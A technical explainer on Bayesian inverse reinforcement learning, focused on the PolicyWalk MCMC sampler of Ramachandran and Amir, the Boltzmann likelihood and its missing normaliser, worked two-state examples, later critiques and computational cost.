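# PolicyWalk and Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling of reward functions in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

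## What problem does a sampler over reward functions solve?

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is a family of statistical methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. They represent the goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation the agent can be in, and return a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. That distribution seldom has a formula simple enough to use directly, so most of the methods draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). An MCMC program moves through the space of possible reward functions so that, over a long run, it visits each region in proportion to its probability. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented the first such sampler for reward functions, called PolicyWalk.

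Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the underlying question to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether observing an optimal controller reveals the cost it minimises. Economists took up versions of it in the 1970s to recover utility functions, and Russell posed it for machine learning in 1998. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that how accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its use. A wrong reward is good enough for imitation if it leads a machine to act well, but not for understanding what a person or an animal prefers.

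### States, policies and values

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. It has N states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s,a,s') that give the chance of landing in state s' after action a in state s, and a discount factor gamma (0 ≤ gamma < 1) that reduces the weight of each later step. In the ordinary problem, the modeller also knows the rewards and looks for good actions. In the inverse problem, the unknown is the reward vector R, which lists one reward per state. Ramachandran and Amir attach rewards to states alone because demonstrations usually carry little information about the worth of separate actions, but several later samplers give every state-action pair its own reward.

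A policy is a rule that names an action for each state. Its value at a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by gamma^t. That total equals the reward here plus gamma times the average value of the next state. For all N states at once, with T now standing for the N-by-N matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, this reads

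V = R + gamma T V, and therefore V = (I - gamma T)^-1 R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because gamma is below 1. The matrix depends on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards, so the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of R. Double every reward and the values double; average two reward vectors and the values average too.

Looking for the best policy destroys this convenience. The optimal Q-value Q*(s,a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

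Q*(s,a) = R(s) + gamma × [average over s' of max over a' of Q*(s',a')].

Q* appears on both sides of the Bellman optimality equation, and on the right it is inside a maximum, so a program has to solve for it iteratively rather than with a single matrix inversion. Computing Q* for a given reward vector is the planning step, which accounts for most of the computation in these samplers.

A very small example shows all of this at work. Take two states, 0 and 1, with rewards R0 and R1. There are two actions, "stay" and "move", and both always succeed. Let gamma = 0.5. A reward r collected at every step forever is then worth r / (1 - 0.5) = 2r. Wherever the agent starts, it does best to spend every step after the present one in the better state, so the optimal values are

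V*(0) = R0 + max(R0, R1) and V*(1) = R1 + max(R0, R1).

Moving out of state 0 has Q*(0,move) = R0 + 0.5 V*(1), and staying there has Q*(0,stay) = R0 + 0.5 V*(0). Subtract one from the other and the maximum drops out:

Q*(0,move) - Q*(0,stay) = gamma (R1 - R0).

At R = (0,1), for instance, the optimal values of states 0 and 1 are 1 and 2. In state 0, moving is worth 1 and staying is worth 0.5. For the policy "move in state 0, stay in state 1", the matrix formula gives R0 + R1 and 2 R1, which are the same state values. This policy is optimal as long as R1 is at least R0. When R0 is larger, a different policy is optimal and a different linear formula applies.

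### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Suppose an observer sees the expert move from state 0 to state 1. A reward vector explains the move if R1 is greater than or equal to R0, since both actions are equally good when the two rewards are equal.

In every MDP, a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies optimal, so it is always a formal solution to the inverse problem, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the existence of many such solutions "degeneracy". Trivial solutions are easy to reject, but several sensible rewards can also explain the same behavior. Ramachandran and Amir draw a small MDP in which the expert's chosen action in state s1 leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 and s3 with probability 0.3 each. The expert keeps returning to s1, perhaps because s1 has a high reward,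 or perhaps because s2 or s3 does and each return to s1 gives another chance of reaching it.

More data does not necessarily remove the ambiguity about the reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what remains unknown even with infinitely many observations. One well-known source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds gamma Phi(s') - Phi(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s', where Phi is any function of the state. In the discounted sum of rewards along a path, the added terms cancel except for -Phi(starting state). Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

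Cao and colleagues quantify the ambiguity for a closely related type of expert, whose objective includes a bonus for randomness in its actions. With N states, k actions and a separate reward for each state-action pair, there are Nk unknowns. Complete knowledge of the expert's policy supplies N(k - 1) independent numbers, which leaves N degrees of freedom. For 100 states and four actions, the policy supplies 300 numbers for 400 unknowns, and further observation in that environment cannot determine the remaining 100. Cao and colleagues also show that observing the same expert under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can recover the reward up to a constant.

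Real demonstrations are finite, which adds ordinary statistical uncertainty to the problem's built-in ambiguity. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) give both as reasons not to settle for a single estimate. Many non-Bayesian methods return only the reward that scores best on an added criterion, such as the margin between the expert's policy and alternative policies. A distribution over rewards retains the competing explanations, so a planner can act cautiously where they disagree or ask the expert for a demonstration where it would be most informative.

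### The reward posterior

Write D for the demonstrations, the K observed state-action pairs of the expert. Bayes' rule gives the reward posterior, the distribution over reward vectors once the demonstrations are in:

p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D).

The prior p(R) expresses what the observer believed beforehand. The likelihood p(D | R) is the probability that an expert with reward R would have acted as this one did, and it requires a model of how experts choose. Nearly all the samplers in this literature use the Boltzmann likelihood,

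p(D | R) = product over the K pairs (s,a) of exp(alpha Q*(s,a)) / [sum over a' of exp(alpha Q*(s,a'))].

The modelled expert is more likely to choose better actions but can make mistakes, and worse mistakes are rarer. The rationality coefficient alpha controls how rare mistakes are. At alpha = 0 the expert picks at random, and when alpha is large it almost always picks the best action. The product form assumes that the expert's choices are independent given R.

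In the two-state example let alpha = 2, and let the only demonstration be "move" in state 0. With two actions the Boltzmann formula depends only on the difference between their Q-values, which is gamma (R1 - R0), and alpha times gamma is 1. The likelihood is therefore

p(D | R) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(R1 - R0))).

At R = (0,1), the likelihood of the expert's move is 0.731. At (0,0), where the expert has no reason to prefer either action, it is 0.5. At (1,0), where the move was a mistake, it is 0.269. So one observation shifts belief towards R1 being larger without ruling out any of these reward functions.

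The assumed Boltzmann model of the expert is not very realistic for people. Skalse and Abate stress that any simple model of this kind misdescribes human choice to some degree. For example, people discount the future along a different curve from the one an MDP assumes, and many avoid risk. Even a perfect sampler can't correct a bad model, because it draws from the posterior which that model implies.

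Ramachandran and Amir offer several priors. The simplest is uniform, with every reward between -Rmax and Rmax equally likely, independently in each state. A Gaussian prior centred on zero suits problems in which most states matter little. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use one with a standard deviation of 10 in their gridworld tests. Ramachandran and Amir also suggest a flat prior over all real numbers, but this does not work with the likelihood above, because adding the same constant to every reward raises all Q-values equally and leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the total probability would be infinite.

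The posterior's numerator is easy to evaluate at any one R, but its denominator, p(D), is the integral of that numerator over all N rewards at once. Q* is linear in R only within a region where one policy stays optimal, and with N states and k actions there are k^N candidate policies, which is already more than four billion for 16 states and four actions. Even within a single region, the integrand is a product of Boltzmann ratios and the prior, and its integral generally has no closed formula. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) allow for a few special cases. The two-state example is one, but a larger problem is unlikely to be. With a uniform prior between -1 and 1 on each reward, swapping R0 and R1 turns a likelihood of L into 1 - L, so the average likelihood, p(D), is exactly one half.

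Users mostly need averages over the posterior, which can be estimated from a set of samples. The mean reward vector minimises the expected squared error of the estimate. It is also enough for choosing a policy. Because the value V of a fixed policy is linear in the reward R, the policy's expected value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The best policy for an uncertain observer is therefore the optimal policy for the mean reward, which can be found by planning once after sampling. (Ramachandran and Amir state this for every norm of the loss across states, but the linearity argument alone covers only the plain sum of the losses.) In the two-state example with the uniform prior, numerical integration gives a posterior mean of about -0.15 for R0 and 0.15 for R1, and a probability of about 65% that state 1 is the better state. An apprentice should therefore go to state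 1 and stay there, although the evidence that it is better is fairly weak.

### Metropolis-Hastings

The basic algorithm for drawing such samples is Metropolis-Hastings. It keeps one current reward vector and repeats a short cycle. First it proposes a candidate near the current point, for instance by adding a small random step. Next it computes the posterior density at the candidate divided by the density at the current point. If the ratio is 1 or more, the chain moves to the candidate. If the ratio is below 1, the chain moves with a probability equal to the ratio and otherwise stays, in which case the current point goes into the record a second time. (When steps in one direction are more likely than steps back, the ratio needs a correction factor; a symmetric random step needs none.)

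Suppose the chain for the two-state example is at (0,0), under the uniform prior, and proposes (0,1). The posterior ratio is 0.731 / 0.5 = 1.46, so the chain moves. If it later proposes the step back, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.731 = 0.684, so it accepts about two times in three. It never accepts a candidate outside the box, where the prior density is zero. Under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, (0,0) is 1.65 times as dense as (0,1) before any data. This raises the ratio for the step back to 1.13, so the chain always accepts it.

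This rule produces the right distribution because it balances the moves between each pair of points. Imagine many chains already distributed in proportion to the posterior, with 0.5 units of them at (0,0) for every 0.731 units at (0,1). If every chain proposes moving to the other point, all 0.5 units at (0,0) move, and a fraction 0.684 of those at (0,1) move the other way, which is also 0.731 × 0.684 = 0.5 units. The moves cancel for every pair of points, so the distribution does not change. If the proposals can eventually reach every part of the space, a single chain run for long enough visits points in those same proportions.

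The ratio also removes the need to compute the intractable integral p(D), which cancels because it is in the denominator of both densities. The constant in the prior cancels too, as do the probabilities of the observed state transitions, which do not depend on the reward (Bajgar and colleagues, 2024). *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses an acceptance probability equal to prior times likelihood at the new reward weights, divided by the same product at the old weights, and capped at 1.

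The sum over actions in the Boltzmann likelihood does not cancel, because it changes with R. Ramachandran and Amir write the likelihood as exp(alpha × the sum of the Q*-values) divided by a normalising constant Z, and then drop Z along with the terms that do cancel. Taken literally, this gives a different posterior. In the two-state example, the reward vectors (-1,0) and (0,1) have the same difference R1 - R0 and therefore the same likelihood, 0.731. Without the sum over actions, the second would count as exp(4), or about 55, times as probable as the first, only because all its rewards are higher.

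### Burn-in, mixing and effective sample size

The early points of a chain reflect its starting point more than the posterior. Users therefore discard an initial stretch, called the burn-in or warm-up, during which many programs also tune their step size. Katupilla and Lakshminath discard the first 100 of 500 sweeps. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes runs with 100 warm-up steps followed by 200 to 1,000 more, depending on the environment.

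Mixing is the speed at which a chain stops depending on its starting point and explores the whole posterior. It depends heavily on step size, because long random steps mostly land in improbable regions and are rejected, while short ones are usually accepted but barely move the chain. Katupilla and Lakshminath tried four step sizes on a grid of 100 states. The smallest gave an error in the recovered weights of 1.161, against 1.054 for a step ten times as large, and they attribute its poor result to slow mixing. This is weak evidence, because the comparison used only one random seed and the smallest step scored better at sorting the demonstrations by expert, but the general argument about step size is sound enough without it.

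Successive points of a chain resemble one another, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent draws. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate a mean as precisely as the chain does. For n correlated draws, the usual formula is n / (1 + 2S), where S is the sum of the correlations between draws one step apart, two steps apart and so on. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.99 and the correlation decays geometrically, the divisor is 199, and a million draws are equivalent to about 5,000 independent ones. Keeping only every second draw, as in the PAC experiments, lowers the correlation among the remaining draws but adds no information.

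### The cost of one density ratio

The likelihood is the only part of the Metropolis-Hastings cycle that takes much computation. It contains Q*, which changes with each candidate R, so every proposal requires a planning step, even if the chain then rejects it. In the two-state example, planning took one line of algebra. In general, a program might use value iteration, which starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the equation for Q*. Each update multiplies the worst error by at most gamma. Katupilla and Lakshminath apply 100 updates per likelihood evaluation, using a softened version of the equation and gamma = 0.95, which guarantees an error of at most 0.6% of the initial one. On their grid of 100 states and four actions, with a full table of transition probabilities, each update takes 40,000 multiplications and each evaluation takes four million.

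Slow mixing adds to the computation because the chain needs more samples. For a gridworld of nine states, Bajgar and colleagues (2024) collected a million samples with the original PolicyWalk because its draws were so strongly correlated. Ramachandran and Amir called the calculation of Q* at each point "an expensive operation", and they designed PolicyWalk to start planning for each new reward vector from the previous optimal policy instead of from scratch.

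## How does PolicyWalk move through the space of rewards?

PolicyWalk adds one idea to GridWalk, an older algorithm that moves a point at random over a regular grid. Mathematicians studied such walks as a way to draw random points from a convex body and estimate its volume. Ramachandran and Amir build on the definition of GridWalk in Vempala's *Geometric Random Walks* (2005).

### GridWalk

The walk moves on a grid of points whose coordinates are all whole multiples of a spacing delta. Two grid points are neighbours if they differ by delta in exactly one coordinate, so each point in N dimensions has 2N neighbours. At each step the walk picks one of these neighbours uniformly at random, moves there if the neighbour is inside the body, and otherwise stays where it is. Over a long run it visits every grid point in the body equally often.

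In the reward problem, each coordinate is the reward of one state. Under the uniform prior, the body is a cube containing all reward vectors with entries between -Rmax and Rmax. Each step raises or lowers the reward of only one state by delta. The walk also needs the Metropolis-Hastings acceptance rule to visit points in proportion to the posterior instead of equally often. *Random Walks in a Convex Body and an Improved Volume Algorithm* credits Applegate and Kannan with combining this rule with the random walk to sample non-uniform distributions.

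If one state already has the reward Rmax, one of the neighbours lies outside the cube. When the walk proposes that neighbour, it rejects it, stays put and counts the current point again. Choosing only among the neighbours inside the cube would avoid these rejections, but it would bias the sample because the walk would leave the edge too often. From an inner point, the walk would propose a given neighbour on the edge with probability 1/(2N). From that edge point, which has one neighbour fewer, it would propose the step back with probability 1/(2N - 1).

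Staying put also keeps the walk from alternating between two halves of the grid. Every move changes the sum of the coordinates by delta, up or down, so a walk that accepted every proposal would switch halves at each step, as if moving between the black and white squares of a chessboard. After an even number of steps, it would always be in the half where it started. Vempala avoids this by using "lazy" walks, which do nothing half the time. PolicyWalk has no such rule, but the rejected proposals at the edge are enough to break the alternation.

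The grid is too large to visit in full. With Rmax = 2 and delta = 0.5, each state has nine possible rewards, which gives 81 grid points for two states and about 1.9 quadrillion for 16. A smaller delta approximates the continuous posterior more closely but makes each step shorter.

### The algorithm, line by line

GridWalk must compute the posterior density at every candidate reward vector, which requires the optimal Q-values. PolicyWalk obtains these Q-values by storing the current reward vector R and a policy pi that is optimal for R.

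1. Pick a random grid point R.
2. Run policy iteration on R to find an optimal policy pi.
3. Pick one of the neighbours of R at random as the candidate R'.
4. Compute the Q-values of pi under R', that is, the return from taking each action once in each state and following pi afterwards.
5. Check whether any state has an action with a higher Q-value than the action that pi prescribes there.
6. If there is one, run policy iteration on R', starting from pi, to find a policy pi' that is optimal for R'. If there is none, let pi' be pi.
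7. With probability min(1, p(R' | D) / p(R | D)), replace R by R' and pi by pi'. Otherwise keep both R and pi, and throw the candidate and any repaired policy away. Return to line 3.

Policy iteration, which appears in lines 2 and 6, alternates between evaluating a policy by solving the linear equation V = R + gamma T V and switching each state to the action with the highest Q-value under that policy. It stops when no switch improves the policy. PolicyWalk runs it from an arbitrary policy only once, in line 2.

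Line 4 is also linear algebra, because the values of a fixed policy are linear in the rewards. Line 5 relies on the standard theorem that a policy for an MDP is optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it chooses has the highest Q-value under that policy. A program can therefore check whether pi is still optimal for R' without searching through other policies. If pi is still optimal, its Q-values under R' are the optimal ones, and the program can use them directly in the likelihood. If not, Ramachandran and Amir expect the new optimal policy to differ only slightly from pi, so a few rounds of policy iteration should be enough to find it.

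The 2007 pseudocode ends with "Return R", which outputs a single reward vector. To estimate a posterior mean, a user records R after every pass through line 7, including passes in which the chain did not move.

PolicyWalk samples from the same distribution as GridWalk because the stored policy affects only how the program finds Q*. The posterior density at R' depends on R' and on Q* for R', and Q* is unique even when several policies are optimal. Both algorithms propose the same neighbours with the same probabilities and compare the same two densities. Given the same starting point and the same random numbers, they would visit the same reward vectors in the same order.

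This argument doesn't depend on the grid, because the check in line 5 works for any candidate reward. The candidate could come from the "ball walk" in Vempala's survey, which steps to a random point within distance delta, or from "hit-and-run", which jumps to a random point along a random line. Short steps only make it more likely that the old policy is still optimal.

### Three moves in the two-state example

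Take the two-state example again, with gamma = 0.5, alpha = 2 and one demonstration, "move" in state 0. Let delta be 0.5, and let each reward range from -2 to 2, a wider box than before, to leave room for the third move. The chain is at R = (0,1) and stores the policy "move in state 0, stay in state 1". For any rewards R0 and R1, this policy has the Q-values

Q(0,move) = R0 + R1 and Q(0,stay) = 1.5 R0 + 0.5 R1,

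Q(1,stay) = 2 R1 and Q(1,move) = 0.5 R0 + 1.5 R1.

The four neighbours of (0,1) are (0.5,1), (-0.5,1), (0,1.5) and (0,0.5). Suppose the program picks (0.5,1). Under the new rewards, leaving state 0 is worth 1.5 and staying there is worth 1.25. Staying in state 1 is worth 2 and leaving it is worth 1.75. The stored policy takes the better action in both states, so it is still optimal and the program does not need to plan again. The likelihood of the demonstration is 1 / (1 + exp(-2 × 0.25)) = 0.622. At (0,1) it was 0.731, and the prior is the same at both points, so the chain accepts the move with probability 0.622 / 0.731 = 0.85. Suppose it accepts and moves to (0.5,1).

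The second candidate is (1,1). All four Q-values are now 2. Line 5 checks only for a strictly better action, so PolicyWalk ignores the ties and keeps the stored policy again. The likelihood is 0.5, and the acceptance probability is 0.5 / 0.622 = 0.80.

From (1,1) the program proposes (1.5,1), where the stored policy is no longer optimal. Under that policy, moving out of state 0 is worth 2.5 but staying is worth 2.75, and staying in state 1 is worth 2 but leaving is worth 2.25. Policy iteration switches both actions, which gives "stay in state 0, move in state 1", and evaluates the result. State 0 is now worth 3 and state 1 is worth 2.5. A second check finds no better action in either state, so one round of improvement is enough. The optimal Q-values in state 0 are 2.75 for moving and 3 for staying, so the likelihood of the demonstration is 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)) = 0.378, and the chain accepts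 with probability 0.378 / 0.5 = 0.76. If it accepts, it stores (1.5,1) with the new policy. If it rejects, it records (1,1) again and keeps the old policy, which is still optimal there.

In this very small problem, the outdated policy happens to give the same acceptance probability, because it undervalues both actions in state 0 by 0.25 and the error cancels in the difference. In general, a policy that is no longer optimal undervalues some actions more than others, so a chain that did not repair the policy would sample from the wrong distribution.

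### The missing normaliser

These acceptance probabilities use the Boltzmann likelihood with its sum over actions. The 2007 paper has a constant Z in place of that sum. Ramachandran and Amir merge Z with p(D) into a single constant, then drop it because, they say, a sampler needs only the ratio of the densities at two points.

The remark is correct for p(D) but not for Z, which changes with R. The formula can also be read as requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 across all state-action pairs. Z is then a longer sum, but it still changes with R, so it has to stay in the acceptance ratio on either reading.

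The three moves show how much difference this makes. The last column gives the weight that a sampler would use if it dropped Z.

| Reward vector (R0, R1) | Q*(0,move) | Q*(0,stay) | Boltzmann likelihood | exp(alpha Q*(0,move)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 7.4 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.622 | 20.1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 54.6 |
| (1.5, 1) | 2.75 | 3 | 0.378 | 244.7 |

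Each move makes state 0 more attractive, so the expert's decision to leave it looks less sensible, and the Boltzmann likelihood falls by about half over the three moves. The weight without Z grows 33-fold. Its ratio for the first move is 20.1 / 7.4, or e ≈ 2.72, compared with 0.85 for the normalised likelihood, and a chain using it would accept all three moves with certainty. The expert collects R0 before leaving state 0, so a higher R0 raises the value of leaving as well as the value of staying. The normalised likelihood compares these two values, but the weight without Z depends only on the value of the action the expert chose, so it favours any reward vector that makes this action valuable in absolute terms.

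Adding the same constant c to every reward leaves the normalised likelihood unchanged, so only the prior constrains the overall level of the rewards. Without the normaliser Z, this shift multiplies the weight of K demonstrations by exp(K alpha c / (1 - gamma)), because every Q-value rises by c / (1 - gamma). For ten demonstrations with alpha = 1 and gamma = 0.95, raising every reward by 0.1 multiplies this weight by exp(20), which is nearly 500 million.

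Leaving out the normaliser Z raises some rewards more than others, so it can change which policy is optimal, whereas a common shift would not. In the two-state example with both rewards uniform between -1 and 1, the normalised posterior gave a probability of 65% that state 1 is better. Integrating the weight without Z over the same box gives means of 0.60 for R0 and 0.37 for R1, and a probability of only 37% that state 1 is better. An apprentice that planned with these means would go to state 0 and stay there, although the only thing the expert did was leave it. The problem remains with a Gaussian prior. With a standard deviation of 1 for each reward, the most probable reward vector is about (-0.34, 0.34) with Z and (3, 1) without it.

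Other researchers noticed this weakness early. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* calls the exponential term an "ad hoc choice" and "probably the weakest point in this approach". It writes the 2007 method's acceptance probability as a ratio of two exponentials with no normaliser. Its own model uses a softmax, which is the Boltzmann rule with its normalising sum over actions.

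Most later work uses the normalised form of the likelihood, usually attributing it to Ramachandran and Amir, although their paper did not print it. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the 2007 likelihood with the sum over actions in the denominator. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and the ValueWalk paper by Bajgar and colleagues do the same. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the likelihood as a softmax that favours rewards under which the expert's actions have higher Q-values than the alternatives, which is true only with the normaliser.

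*Bayesian Inverse RL* (Sahu, 2022) documents a public implementation of PolicyWalk, adapted from an earlier repository and tested on Frozen Lake, a small gridworld. The code follows the pseudocode closely, with separate functions to draw a random grid point, propose a step within the limits set by Rmax, check whether the stored policy is still optimal, and compute the ratio of two posteriors. The documentation gives no formula for that ratio, so anyone who reuses such code should look for the sum over actions in the likelihood before trusting the samples. A simple test is to add a constant to every reward and see whether the likelihood changes.

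In a finite MDP, there is no computational reason to leave the normalising sum out of the likelihood. Once the program has the Q-values, the sum takes one exponential per action for each demonstration, which is trivial next to planning. The sum becomes hard to compute when the human input is a whole trajectory or a continuous movement, because it then covers every input the person could have given. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) calls this problem in robotics "doubly intractable" because standard MCMC removes p(D) but not the normaliser inside the likelihood. According to the paper's survey, earlier Bayesian methods ignored that normaliser, estimated it by sampling, or replaced it with the reward of the best trajectory.

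### The experiments of 2007

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on randomly generated MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and true rewards drawn independently from Gaussian distributions. They simulated two imperfect experts. One learned its policy by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates Q-values from experience, with its learning rate controlled so that it came reasonably close to the optimal policy without reaching it. The other planned only k steps ahead, with k slightly below the problem's relevant horizon. Neither expert chose its actions by the Boltzmann rule, so the experiment also tested, to some extent, whether the method still works when its model of the expert is wrong.

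The sampler used a uniform prior. Ramachandran and Amir compared it with Ng and Russell's algorithm, which uses linear programming to search for a reward function that makes the expert's policy optimal by a wide margin. They measured reward loss as the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true reward vectors. Policy loss was the value, summed over all states, that an apprentice loses by following the learned policy under the true rewards. They report a substantial improvement on both measures for both experts, shown as curves without error bars or a table of values.

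The comparison favours the Bayesian method to some degree, because both experts made mistakes and Ng and Russell's older algorithm searches for rewards under which the expert makes none. The two methods are otherwise closely related. Ramachandran and Amir state a theorem that, if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, the older algorithm returns the most probable reward vector of the Bayesian model under a Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero. The comparison was therefore partly between the posterior's mean and its peak. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean because the posterior typically has several peaks.

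Choi and Kim dispute that preference with a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero between, so the first action is optimal everywhere. The demonstrations show the optimal action in every state, and only the two end rewards are unknown. Even with priors centred on the true values, the posterior mean leads to the wrong action in the leftmost state, while the posterior peak leads to the correct one. With a uniform prior, the mean leads to the wrong action in two states. The policy computed from the mean still maximises expected value under the posterior, by the linearity argument. But the posterior includes many rewards under which the demonstrated actions would be mistakes, and these pull the mean away from the rewards that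 fit the expert's policy.

Choi and Kim also reran the 2007 method in gridworlds. In a gridworld with 576 states and 36 unknown reward weights, the distance from the true weights was 3.27 with a uniform prior and 0.86 with the Gaussian prior from which the true weights were drawn. The policy was still worse with the Gaussian prior, losing 2.21 in value compared with 1.38 for the uniform prior. Choi and Kim's own method, which searches for the peak of the posterior, lost only 0.16 with the same Gaussian prior and likelihood. The 2007 method may have lost more because it averages over sampled rewards, or because its chain had not run for long enough. With 144 weights the gap nearly vanished, at 0.54 against 0.45. These results support the claim that the 2007 method recovers useful rewards, but they suggest that its advantage over other methods is less general than the 2007 curves imply.

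In a separate experiment on a 16-state MDP, Ramachandran and Amir compared rewards sampled by PolicyWalk with generated rewards that had all led the expert to produce the same trajectory. This is a sensible check, because keeping only the generated rewards that reproduce the data samples a posterior without a Markov chain. They plotted the rewards of two arbitrarily chosen states and judged the two clouds of points to be very close. The agreement is also slight evidence that their program included the normaliser. Without it, the samples should have crowded towards high rewards, unless alpha was small or the plotted states had little to do with the demonstrations. The evidence is limited because the comparison was visual and covered only two of the 16 rewards in a single problem.

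The last experiment concerned the prior. In simulated adventure games, an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in only one fact often have similar rewards, because, for instance, the lock no longer matters once the agent has picked up the treasure. Ramachandran and Amir expressed this with an Ising prior, which they borrowed from the physics of magnets:

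p(R) proportional to exp(-J × [sum over neighbouring pairs of R(s) R(s')] - H × [sum over s of R(s)]).

J sets how strongly neighbouring rewards depend on each other, and H sets whether rewards tend to be high or low. (With the signs as printed, J must be negative for neighbouring states to tend towards similar rewards.) The Ising prior suits a grid walk because each step requires looking only at the neighbours of one state. When a proposal raises R(s) by delta, the logarithm of the prior changes by -delta × (J × [sum of the rewards of the neighbours of s] + H). On games with 10 to 1,000 states, the Ising prior gave a clearly lower reward loss than the uniform and Gaussian priors, as one would hope when the prior describes how the games were built. This shows that PolicyWalk can use such knowledge without changing the algorithm.

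Ramachandran and Amir do not give the chain length, burn-in, spacing delta, value of alpha or running time for any of these experiments. This matters most for the largest problems. GridWalk proposes a change to one reward at a time, so a chain of 10,000 steps over 1,000 states would try to change each reward only about ten times, by delta each time. Without the chain length and delta, readers cannot tell whether the chain behind the estimates at 1,000 states had explored the posterior or was still near its starting point. The paper's convergence theorem gives some reason for optimism, but only under restrictive conditions.

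*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* later found that 10,000 samples, with 2,000 steps of burn-in, were sufficient for random MDPs and small mazes, including for its version of the 2007 method. That version replaced the grid walk with a plain Metropolis-Hastings sampler and started from the solution of Ng and Russell's algorithm, because exploratory runs had shown that the starting point mattered most to the method's performance. A chain that runs long enough gives the same answer from any start, so this finding suggests that some of those exploratory chains had not converged.

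## How much computation does keeping the old policy save?

PolicyWalk visits the same reward vectors as a GridWalk that plans from scratch, so storing the policy can only reduce the computation in each step. Ramachandran and Amir call their procedure efficient but do not count its operations. The saving depends on how often the optimal policy changes and on whether the program stores anything besides the policy.

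### Starting policy iteration from the old policy

Each round of policy iteration solves N linear equations for the values of the current policy, which takes on the order of N^3 operations if any state can lead to any other. It then computes the Q-value of each of the k actions in each state, which takes on the order of kN^2.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that policy iteration needs only a few rounds to converge, but the best known upper bound is much higher. *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) gives this bound, which Wu and De Loera (2022) cite in *Geometric Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes*. The bound is proportional to m/(1 - gamma) × log(1/(1 - gamma)), where m is the total number of actions across all states, here kN. For 16 states with four actions each and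 gamma = 0.95, this is about 3,800 rounds, times an unspecified constant. The bound holds for any starting policy, so it cannot show that starting from a good one reduces the number of rounds.

A simple argument shows that the old policy is a good start. Raising one reward by delta raises the value of every policy, in every state, by between 0 and delta/(1 - gamma). The old policy was optimal before the change, so afterwards it falls short of the new optimum by at most delta/(1 - gamma). The same limit holds when the reward falls by delta. *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that the improvement step is equivalent to a step of Newton's method, which typically converges very fast from a point near the solution.

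Value iteration benefits less from starting with the previous solution. Suppose every value must be accurate to within 0.01, with gamma = 0.95 and Rmax = 2. If value iteration starts from zero, the initial error can be as large as 40, and guaranteeing that accuracy takes 162 backups, each of which applies the Bellman optimality equation once to all states. If it starts from the previous optimal values, the initial error is at most 10 for delta = 0.5, and it still needs 135 backups. With delta = 0.05, it needs 90.

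Policy iteration can do better because a policy that is still optimal needs only one round. If an arbitrary start takes five rounds, starting from the old policy cuts the computation by at most a factor of five. To save more, the program must also avoid solving the N equations again.

### The cost of one proposal

The 2007 paper does not explain how to avoid this, but a method follows from its formula for the values. Let M be the matrix (I - gamma T)^-1 for the stored policy, so that V = M R. If the program keeps M in memory and a proposal changes the reward of state s by delta, the new values are

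V' = V + delta × (column s of M).

This takes N multiplications. Entry j of the column is the expected discounted number of visits to s when the agent starts in j. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) uses the same relation between a change in rewards and a change in values.

Checking whether the policy is still optimal takes more computation than updating V. With a full transition table, computing all the Q-values takes kN^2 multiplications. In a gridworld, where each action leads to only a few cells, it takes a small multiple of kN. A program with a full table can also reduce the check to about kN multiplications by storing, for each action, the product of that action's transition matrix and M. For each action, the Q-values then change by a multiple of one column of the stored product, plus delta in state s.

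Now suppose the best action in one state s changes from a to b. Only row s of T changes. Let d be the new row minus the old one. The Sherman-Morrison formula, which *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves for matrices of this form, gives the new inverse as

M' = M + gamma × (column s of M) × (row d M) / (1 - gamma × [entry s of d M]).

This is called a rank-one update because it adds the product of one column and one row. Computing the row d M, a weighted sum of rows of M, takes up to N^2 multiplications, and adding the product takes another N^2. *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022) uses the formula in the same way, to move from one policy to the next when one state's action changes.

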